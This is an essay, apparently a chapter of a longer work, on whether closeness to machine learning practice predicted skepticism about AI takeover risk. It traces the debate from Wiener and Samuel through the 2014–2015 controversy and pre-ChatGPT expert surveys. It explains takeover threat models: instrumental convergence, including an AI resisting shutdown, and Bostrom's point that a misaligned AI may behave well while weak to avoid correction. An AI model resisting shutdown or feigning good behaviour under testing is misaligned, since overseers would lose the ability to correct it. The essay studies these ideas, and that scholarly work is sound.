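# Why closeness to machine learning practice predicted skepticism about AI risk

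## What the claim says and how closeness can be measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programmers let a system find rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Nearly all of today's leading AI is built this way. For decades before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a handful of well-known people warned that AI might escape human control. Several were mathematicians, physicists or philosophers who had not helped build learning systems, and many of the people who had built them dismissed the warnings. Observers generalized that the closer someone worked to machine learning, the less seriously they took AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes.

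Skeptics often used the generalization as an argument. In July 2017, after Elon Musk called for regulation of AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people who warn about AI "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. A month later, The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017) quoted the law professor Ryan Calo as saying that talk of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people who "possess no formal training in the field".

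The absolute form of the claim, that nobody who works in AI worries about AI risk, is false. Katja Grace, who runs a long series of surveys of AI researchers, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have often assumed this, but many of her respondents do worry. The weaker claim is that people closer to machine learning practice tended to be more skeptical, and this tendency was at least noticeable to people who met both groups. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer remembers three groups at a 2017 meeting on AI in Asilomar, California: people from the tech industry, academic AI researchers, and futurists. The academics disliked speculation about an intelligence explosion, while the futurists opened conversations with it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer finds it much harder to sort people into such groups.

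### What practitioners do and what the worry is

A practitioner is someone whose main work is building, training or publishing on machine learning systems. The core of that work is a loop. The practitioner picks a task, gathers data, and chooses a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. A training program feeds in examples, measures the error in the model's outputs, changes each number slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this millions of times. Then the practitioner tests the model on data that was not used in training. Much of the skill lies in choosing settings that the training program does not adjust, such as the size of the model or of each change, and in guessing which experiments are worth the computer time. A forecasting researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and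 Krueger, 2026) likewise divided AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Many experiments fail, so practitioners regularly see evidence of what present systems cannot do.

The takeover worry concerns systems that did not exist when people first raised it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as a chain of claims about the world by 2070. In this version, it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there are strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the aims people want turns out to be much harder than building ones that look good enough to release. Some agents with unwanted aims seek power over humans, and the problem grows until humanity has lost control altogether. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss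 of humanity's prospects.

The usual explanation for why a machine would seek power without being told to is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by imagining an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance. A means is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. For example, if accepting shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on leaves three others open, and each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, then the agent has a three in four chance of favoring staying on, even without assuming a survival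 instinct.

The same toy case shows a limit of the thesis. If each of two choices leaves two outcomes open, counting outcomes doesn't predict which choice an agent will make, and one has to know what the agent wants. Tarsney proves a general result of this kind and concludes that the thesis contains "an element of truth" but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful, still less pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he has other values that robbery would violate. The central question is whether trained systems will have such values and hold them firmly enough. A practitioner can add that engineers do not draw goals at random but select systems, version after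 version, for doing what users mean. This is a serious point, but it settles the matter only if selection on today's behavior also determines what a far more capable system would do in situations nobody tested.

### Four measures of closeness

Closeness means how near a person's daily work is to building AI systems. Brooks and Calo both discussed it, but they measured different things.

Calo measured closeness by discipline, meaning what someone studied or which department employs them. This is easy to look up but very crude. By this measure, Calo, a lawyer, is about as far from the field as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the people he was criticizing. A computer scientist who has spent thirty years on formal logic and never trained a neural network counts as close.

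Survey researchers mostly measure closeness by publication. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. Anyone can check such a list, and it includes thousands of researchers whom newspapers would be unlikely to contact. But it counts a doctoral student with one paper the same as the head of a laboratory, and it leaves out engineers who build systems and never publish. Two of the conferences also cover AI as a whole, so publishing there does not necessarily mean that someone works closely with machine learning.

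Brooks meant hands-on building. He said that he and his colleagues knew "how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". His own career was in robotics, which only partly overlaps with machine learning. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists a version of this complaint, that safety researchers don't write code, among the objections he collects in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He replies that nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of an engineered pandemic. This reply is fair but incomplete, because someone who has never run machine learning experiments can follow an argument about what a superhuman agent would want, but will probably be worse at judging how soon anyone could build one.

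The remaining measure of closeness is access to unreleased models. This mattered less when a university group could train something comparable to what companies had. Now a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, may use systems internally that outsiders have never seen. Conitzer, an AI professor, is close to machine learning by discipline but writes that he lacks access to the newest internal models. To get some first-hand evidence, he asked an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The AI did this smoothly from a single prompt, though the resulting model was small and not very good. Conversely, a lawyer at a frontier lab may be able to use the newest model all day without knowing how to train one.

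The way closeness is measured can change the result and even reverse it. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that staff at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. If closeness means access to the technology, the closest people in this study took the more dramatic scenario more seriously. The evidence is thin, since 182 people were invited, the sample was not random, and someone can expect AI to automate research without expecting it to take over. It still shows that a claim that people close to AI are skeptical needs to specify the kind of closeness.

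### Four kinds of skepticism

Skepticism about AI risk is the view that AI takeover is impossible, very unlikely, or too distant to deserve attention now. People who hold it often disagree with one another, and Yampolskiy's catalogue lists more than thirty objections. He opposes the skeptics and likens some of them to climate change deniers, but one can use his list without accepting that comparison. Four families of these objections matter most here.

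Some skeptics think takeover cannot happen because no machine will ever surpass human intelligence in every area. They reject the first step of Carlsmith's argument, whatever the date.

Others accept that it could happen but think it is a very long way off. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes this group as seeing no need, or no ability, to worry now. A person may see no need because we have plenty of time, or no ability because useful safety work has to wait until there is something to test it on. Yampolskiy answers that making AI safe might take even longer than making it powerful.

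A third group of skeptics expects powerful machines, possibly soon, but thinks they would be harmless or fixable. On this view, people could switch off or reprogram a misbehaving system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that the drive to control others came from evolution and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. This directly contradicts instrumental convergence, the idea that such a drive can arise without anyone building it in.

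Some people say that other harms, such as biased algorithms, lost jobs and climate change, come first. This is a view about priorities, and someone who holds it can still think the risk from AI is fairly high. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 said that giving AI the right objectives was an important problem and harder than others in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

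Treating these objections as one hides differences between them. Practitioners who have watched models fail for years learn something about how far off human-level AI is, but rather little about whether it would be safe once built. Which group is more skeptical can also change with the objection. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics agreed more than people in industry that human-surpassing AI is too far away to be worth worrying about (3.18 versus 2.93), while people in industry agreed more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 3.27). With fewer than twenty industry respondents, gaps of that size could easily be noise, but they show how the choice of statement could decide which group looks more skeptical.

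### When a disagreement about timing looks like one about danger

Suppose Ruth and Omar both think that human-level AI, if it arrives, brings a 10% chance of catastrophe. They disagree only about when it will arrive. Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that it arrives by 2100, and Omar thinks there is a 90% chance. If the catastrophe requires human-level AI, each person's overall risk estimate for the century is the chance of arrival multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given arrival. Lena, in the last row, agrees with Ruth about timing but thinks the technology is far more dangerous than Ruth and Omar do.

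| | Arrival by 2100 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Omar | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Lena | 20% | 45% | 9% |

The last column alone would mislead a reader into thinking that Omar considers AI more than four times as dangerous as Ruth does, and that Omar and Lena agree. So if practitioners before 2022 gave low figures for the century, they may have doubted only the arrival date.

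Which column a survey captures depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one question, they told respondents to assume that it will exist at some point and asked how good or bad the result would be. Ruth and Omar should give the same answer to that question. In another, they asked for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment within the next 100 years. That question didn't include the assumption, so Ruth's doubts about timing lower her estimate.

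Individuals' public estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from researchers with frontier lab experience: above 10% within a decade, about 50% with no stated time limit, and 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the time frames and conditions differ, nobody can use these figures to rank the three researchers by how dangerous they think AI is. Definitions also vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

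### Why a gap between groups does not show a cause

Even a comparison that used one measure of closeness and one well-worded question would not show whether working on machine learning makes people doubt AI takeover. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. Before the event, at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. It would be rash to attribute the whole gap to the audience's distance from machine learning work, because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

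People's opinions can also affect which occupation they choose. A student who finds the takeover argument frightening may avoid machine learning, or enter it to work on safety. A third factor may also influence both opinion and occupation. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. If machine learning and physics recruit from different parts of the world, average opinions in the two fields could differ even if the work itself had no effect on them.

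Public debate also distorts how much fields appear to disagree. Suppose one in ten physicists and one in ten machine learning researchers fear an AI takeover. Journalists quote the worried physicists, because a physicist who isn't worried about AI is not news, and then call machine learning researchers for a rebuttal. Readers will see only worried physicists and unworried machine learning researchers, even though opinion is the same in both groups.

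Correlations within a single survey have the same weakness. In Field's sample, people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers. Reading the arguments may have raised their concern, or people who were already concerned may have read more. Following the same people as they moved into or out of machine learning would be a better test than any of these comparisons.

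The pattern has four competing explanations. The first is that practitioners doubted AI takeover because they understood the technology better than the people warning about it. The second is that they doubted it because they had seldom examined the arguments for concern. The third is that the pattern is a selection effect, produced by who entered the field, who left it and whom the public noticed, without anyone changing their mind. The fourth is that practitioners stood to gain in career, funding and reputation by doubting the risk, and to lose by openly voicing concern.

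## Who raised the alarm and who dismissed it, 1960 to 2017

### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. To judge a position, such a program scores features such as the pieces each side has and how freely they can move, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The programmer sets the first weights, but the program then uses the record of earlier games to find weights associated with winning, so its play changes in ways the programmer did not specify.

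The mathematician Norbert Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main example of machines slipping out of their makers' control was checkers programs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, these programs could outplay the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

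Losing at checkers is harmless, but Wiener was worried about machines with more important tasks. A machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it went about it, so people may learn too late that they should have switched it off. It also pursues what its owner asked for, which may not be what the owner wants. Wiener wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from badly scored war games could pursue a win on points even if it meant losing the country. Anyone starting a fast and irreversible process therefore had to make certain beforehand that the machine's purpose was "the purpose which we really desire".

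None of this requires a machine with a will of its own. But Wiener also argued, much less carefully, that intelligent machines are like slaves, who cannot be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and that the rule of machines predicted by the nineteenth-century novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer.

Samuel's rebuttal appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives a fuller version of one sentence, in which Samuel insisted, "Wiener to the contrary", that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put into it. Wiener had opened his article by rejecting that claim.

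Samuel had a fair answer to the comparison with slaves but not to the bottle factory example, in which the owner chose the machine's purpose and was ruined when the machine carried it out. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also resemble the instrumental goals in later arguments about takeover, such as the coffee robot's goal of staying switched on.

Samuel had a better argument, which *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported at length. He argued that people have to work out how to instruct a machine before it can do anything clever, so their understanding of it, and therefore their control, would grow with its abilities. He acknowledged one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain. Researchers were already building small devices whose connections strengthened automatically after successful responses, but he thought the chance of building a reasonable copy of the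 brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's leading systems are networks whose connections adjust automatically during training, and engineers can build them without copying the brain or understanding much of what goes on inside them. Samuel's main reason for expecting control to keep pace has therefore not held up well, though this doesn't show that Wiener was right about where this leads.

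Judged by hands-on building, this exchange was the first round of outsiders against builders, but Wiener knew the subject well. U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* introduced him as one of the world's foremost computer experts. He was also more cautious about timing than many builders were. His friends working on chess programs expected master-level play within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make any such prediction. According to Burck, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, still stood by his forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Samuel thought that in about twenty years businessmen might be discussing problems with computers almost as they did with employees, so his calm did not come from thinking that useful machine intelligence was centuries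 away.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. He also criticized Wiener for underestimating computers in 1952, when Wiener still thought them too simple to be dangerous in their own right.

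### Good's explosion and the AAAI panel

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, proposed how machines could get from playing checkers to dominating people, which Wiener had not explained. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

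Good put the danger in a subordinate clause and thought that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early, so his article was not an alarm in Wiener's sense. He showed that a better designer could produce a better designer, but his definition of the machine does not determine how big the resulting explosion would be. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20, however many redesigns follow. If each redesign instead adds at least as much as the one before, the total gain grows without limit.

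More than forty years later, the main scientific society for AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), examined the idea. Its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a panel in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known skeptics. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

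In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One group of panelists proposed telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The report does not include that explanation. The closest it comes is a remark that AI had advanced gracefully and that researchers themselves found the pace somewhat disappointing. The panelists did want more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which is a little hard to square with confidence that one was unlikely.

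Bart Selman, the other chair, later gave a talk on how opinion had changed. In his slides, titled *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the warnings in 2008 and 2009 "came from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years on, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, chiefly because machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that relied on someone describing the machine's surroundings to it, and now systems could start to see and hear for themselves. Much of this came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. He gave no figures, so "a good fraction" is one well-placed person's impression. Still, if he was right, much of the panel's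 comfort had depended on slow progress and weakened when progress sped up, years before ChatGPT.

### The warnings of 2014 and the replies

The dispute reached a much larger public in spring 2014, when The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They argued that no physical law prevents someone from arranging particles to compute better than a human brain does. They wrote that such machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had described, and that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared the arrival of such machines to that of aliens who had announced they would come in a few decades, and said people would do more than wait for them.

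The appeal to physics is a good reply to anyone who thinks superhuman machines are impossible, but it doesn't help predict when they will arrive. The comparison with aliens assumes that such machines are only decades away, which Ng and Brooks would dispute.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, contained the most detailed version of the argument. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine would not automatically care about people. He combined this with instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid self-improvement. He also explained why ordinary testing might not be reassuring. A machine whose goals conflict with ours has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because bad behavior would get it shut down or changed. Its good record would therefore not show what it would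 do once it was strong. This point is central to the disagreement with practitioners, who normally find out whether a system works by testing it. Some AI researchers dismissed the book as philosophy, but that label does not show that the argument is wrong.

The astronomer Martin Rees had already founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Rees had been warning since well before then about a range of new technologies, including AI and engineered diseases. In December 2014 Hawking went further than the newspaper article had. Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016) quotes him telling the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

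These warnings were less independent than a list of famous names suggests. Moss (2014) noted on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. Their article named CSER among the few places doing serious research on the problem, along with the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. These ties don't discredit the scientists, since people naturally join organizations devoted to arguments they find convincing. But several scientists who talk to one another provide less evidence than the same number who reached the conclusion separately.

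The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said, "I don't see any path for the software we write to turn evil." He argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on that productively now and was more concerned about jobs. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, and a year later Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported a shorter version: "Worrying about killer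 robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

Ng's translation example was real evidence that machines learned differently from people, and a builder was well placed to notice it. But it bears on timing rather than safety, and the talk of software turning "evil" missed Wiener's point about the bottle factory. Russell later answered the Mars comparison directly, saying in effect that nobody in 2015 was moving humanity to Mars, but companies were spending heavily on making AI more capable. He added that it would be foolish to plan such a move without asking what people would breathe there.

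The roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed with Ng about timing. In November 2014 he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years. Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, relied more on his argument that engineers need not give machines a drive to dominate. He could have kept that argument even if human-level AI had looked ten years away, but Brooks and Ng would have lost their main reason not to worry.

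### Puerto Rico and the open letter

By then the two sides had already met at a conference the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on January 2–5, 2015. It brought leading AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and people who studied catastrophic risks. According to the institute's page on the *AI conference* (2015), the organizers kept the media out and barred participants from sharing one another's statements without permission, so that people could speak candidly. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the institute and Tallinn paid for the conference.

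An open letter followed within days. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists its signers, who included Russell, Hawking, Bostrom, Rees and Musk. LeCun, Etzioni and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the neural network pioneers whose alarm became famous only after ChatGPT. At least eight of the 25 members of the AAAI panel signed, including Horvitz and Selman. Ryan Calo, the law professor who in 2017 dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse, is among the earliest signers listed in the version that AI Magazine printed under the same title (2015).

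All these people could sign the letter because it committed them to so little. It contains nothing about takeover, extinction or superintelligence, and someone worried only about self-driving cars could agree with every sentence. The signers agreed that AI could bring huge benefits, that researchers should look for ways to avoid "potential pitfalls", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

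The longer document attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with unemployment, legal liability, privacy and software security, but a later part does deal with systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark raise the problem of instrumental convergence and call for research on machines that would not resist correction. They also propose studying the intelligence explosion, while quoting the AAAI panel's skepticism about it. They argue that even if none of this is likely, a "non-negligible" chance of it would justify a modest research effort, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

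This argument has some force against Ng, since a person can think that human-level AI is probably centuries away and still want a little insurance. It doesn't address his other complaint, that nobody knew how to do useful work on the problem yet. Russell and his co-authors tried to answer that complaint by listing research topics. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants by watching what they do. The papers they cited for it included one from 2000 by Ng and Russell. The two men took opposite sides in the public argument even though they had worked on the same technique and had much the same technical knowledge.

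The signatures are good evidence that many prominent practitioners thought research on making AI reliable was respectable and timely, but no evidence that they expected takeover. LeCun, for example, signed without expecting it. The total number of signatures is even less informative. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 signers on January 11. The number later passed 8,000, but by then the signers included filmmakers, philosophers and futurists as well as computer scientists.

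### Worried insiders and dismissive outsiders

Some of the people who took the danger seriously were as close to the technology as anyone. Turing, who helped invent the computer and proposed building machines that learn, said in a 1951 talk that machines would probably outstrip human thinking before long and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Like Wiener, he mentioned Butler. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and was trying to build AI himself, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

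Russell is harder to classify. He was an insider by discipline and publications, and he had worked on machine learning as well as older approaches. Some younger deep learning researchers nevertheless saw him as a representative of old-fashioned AI. If critics disqualify every worried expert as the wrong kind of expert, no evidence could disprove the claim that experts don't worry. A reasonable version of the objection is that deep learning specialists knew most about the methods that were actually advancing, but critics who make it should apply the same standard to Brooks, whose career was in robotics.

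Some people outside machine learning also dismissed the risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2015 that intelligence does not imply a desire to dominate, and that people who expect machines to seize power are projecting a human, and rather male, psychology onto them. LeCun held a similar view, but Pinker reached his without building neural networks. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book in 2014, maintained that computers have no beliefs or desires and so cannot want to kill anyone. Closeness to machine learning cannot explain either man's opinion. Both drew their arguments from their own fields, as the physicists did with their argument about particles.

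In May 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a list called *AI Researchers on AI Risk* to answer the claim, common in the press that year, that no real experts were concerned. He named about a dozen, including Russell, Legg, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and David McAllester, who had sat on the AAAI panel. The list refutes that claim, but it doesn't show how common such concern was, because Alexander went looking for researchers who shared it. He could have compiled a list of skeptics at least as long. Not everyone he named was alarmed, either. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to displace humans and rather welcomed the prospect.

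Alexander also noticed that the two camps recommended similar things, and the open letter supports this. The believers wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem and did not want to ban AI research. The skeptics he quoted wanted more or less the same, so much of the quarrel was about how worried to sound.

### How much the press contributed

Journalists made the division look neater than it was. The article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek ran under a headline that named only Hawking, although Russell was the one who worked on AI. The interview with Ng contrasted him, as someone who "builds artificial intelligence systems for a living", with Hawking and Musk, whom the writer described as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". The same interview later mentioned that Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling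 the company to Google. But a reader who saw only the two headlines would have learned about a worried physicist and an unworried engineer, and not about Russell or Hassabis.

Press coverage sometimes made practitioners sound more alarmed than they were. When the AAAI panel met and concluded that loss of control was unlikely, The New York Times ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009) preserves. The panelists did worry about criminals using AI, but the headline suggests nearly the opposite of what the chairs reported about superintelligence. In 2015, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* presented the open letter as a response to fears of AI "developing beyond human control", a subject that appears only in the document attached to the letter. These errors are hard to explain if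 the press was simply manufacturing a split between insiders and outsiders.

Some evidence of the split also comes directly from researchers rather than journalists. Samuel wrote his own rebuttal, and the AAAI panel recorded its skepticism in its own report. Selman, who attended the panel and later took the issue more seriously, remembered the warnings as coming from outside the field. So there probably was a real difference between the people who led AI research and the people who warned about it, at least around 2009. Press coverage exaggerated that difference, mostly by leaving out the exceptions and by treating doubts about timing, motives and usefulness as a single verdict. By early 2015 the leaders of the field were visibly divided among themselves. These exchanges cannot show the views of the thousands of researchers whom reporters never called.

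## What surveys found before ChatGPT

Surveys reached some researchers whom reporters never contacted. In the oldest survey that asked about takeover, from 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. He asked about the risk of an "ultimate 'takeover' of human affairs by intelligent machines". About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces this result, which Michie reported in a single sentence without saying how many people answered. The evidence is therefore weak, but it suggests that practitioners of the time didn't all share Arthur Samuel's calm.

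### Four groups at different distances from mainstream AI

Müller and Bostrom's own survey is a better test of the pattern because it compared several groups. Between late 2012 and mid-2013, the two philosophers invited about 550 people, and 170 responded. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and most of its members did no technical work. Another had attended two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with broad abilities rather than ones for particular tasks. The other two groups, which were closer to the mainstream, were the members of the Greek AI association, which admits only published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

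The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, which was less strict than the definition in the later AI Impacts surveys. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They separately gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of such machines existing.

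| Group | Answered | Average chance of "extremely bad" | Median year for a 50% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 18% | 2048 |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 2050 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 2050 |

The two mainstream groups gave catastrophe a much lower chance than the other two did, as the pattern predicts. The groups disagreed about how dangerous the machines would be. Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks argued mainly that human-level AI was very far off, but doubts about timing can't explain the gap. The question told everyone to assume that the machines would arrive, and the theorists and the most-cited authors gave dates only two years apart.

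But closeness may not explain the difference either. Müller and Bostrom contrast "theoretical" with "technical" groups and count the general intelligence researchers as theoretical, though they also report that the vast majority of those researchers did technical work. If closeness means hands-on building, the most worried group was fairly close. Its members stood out for believing that it was time to build general intelligence directly. They also answered the survey about ten days after meetings that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted, one of which was about the risks of such machines.

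The mainstream groups were also small, so if one of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 100% instead of 0%, that group's average would have risen by more than three points. Some people also refused to answer because of their opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had given a keynote at the theory conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". His absence probably made the theorists look slightly more worried than they were.

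### Etzioni's poll and the reply

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) criticized the sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts and because people who work on general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early.

Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, tried to improve on earlier surveys by polling AAAI fellows, senior researchers honored by the society for their work. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of 193 fellows, 80 answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts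 Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They mainly objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the most prominent worried experts as unworried in his headline. Bostrom himself thought existing surveys put too little weight on late arrival dates.

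Dafoe and Russell were right about this. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2300 and thought it would be harmless. The poll does show outright skepticism, since a quarter of the fellows who answered said that superintelligence would never arrive. Such skepticism was not new in the field. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to figures that Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organizers.

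Walsh asked both non-experts and experts in AI and robotics the same timing question, a rare direct comparison of people inside and outside the field. The experts typically gave dates decades later than the non-experts did. This fits the idea that people who build AI know how hard it is, but Walsh didn't ask whether AI would be dangerous, and his non-experts were not scientists from other fields.

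Among experts, those closer to machine learning did not predict later dates for high-level machine intelligence. In Walsh's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of it was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 2057 for machine learning researchers on a nearly identical question, and warns that such differences are too small to mean much. Forecasts differed far more by where the machine learning researchers had gone to college. Those who had studied in Asia expected these machines in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74.

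### Machine learning authors in 2016 and 2019

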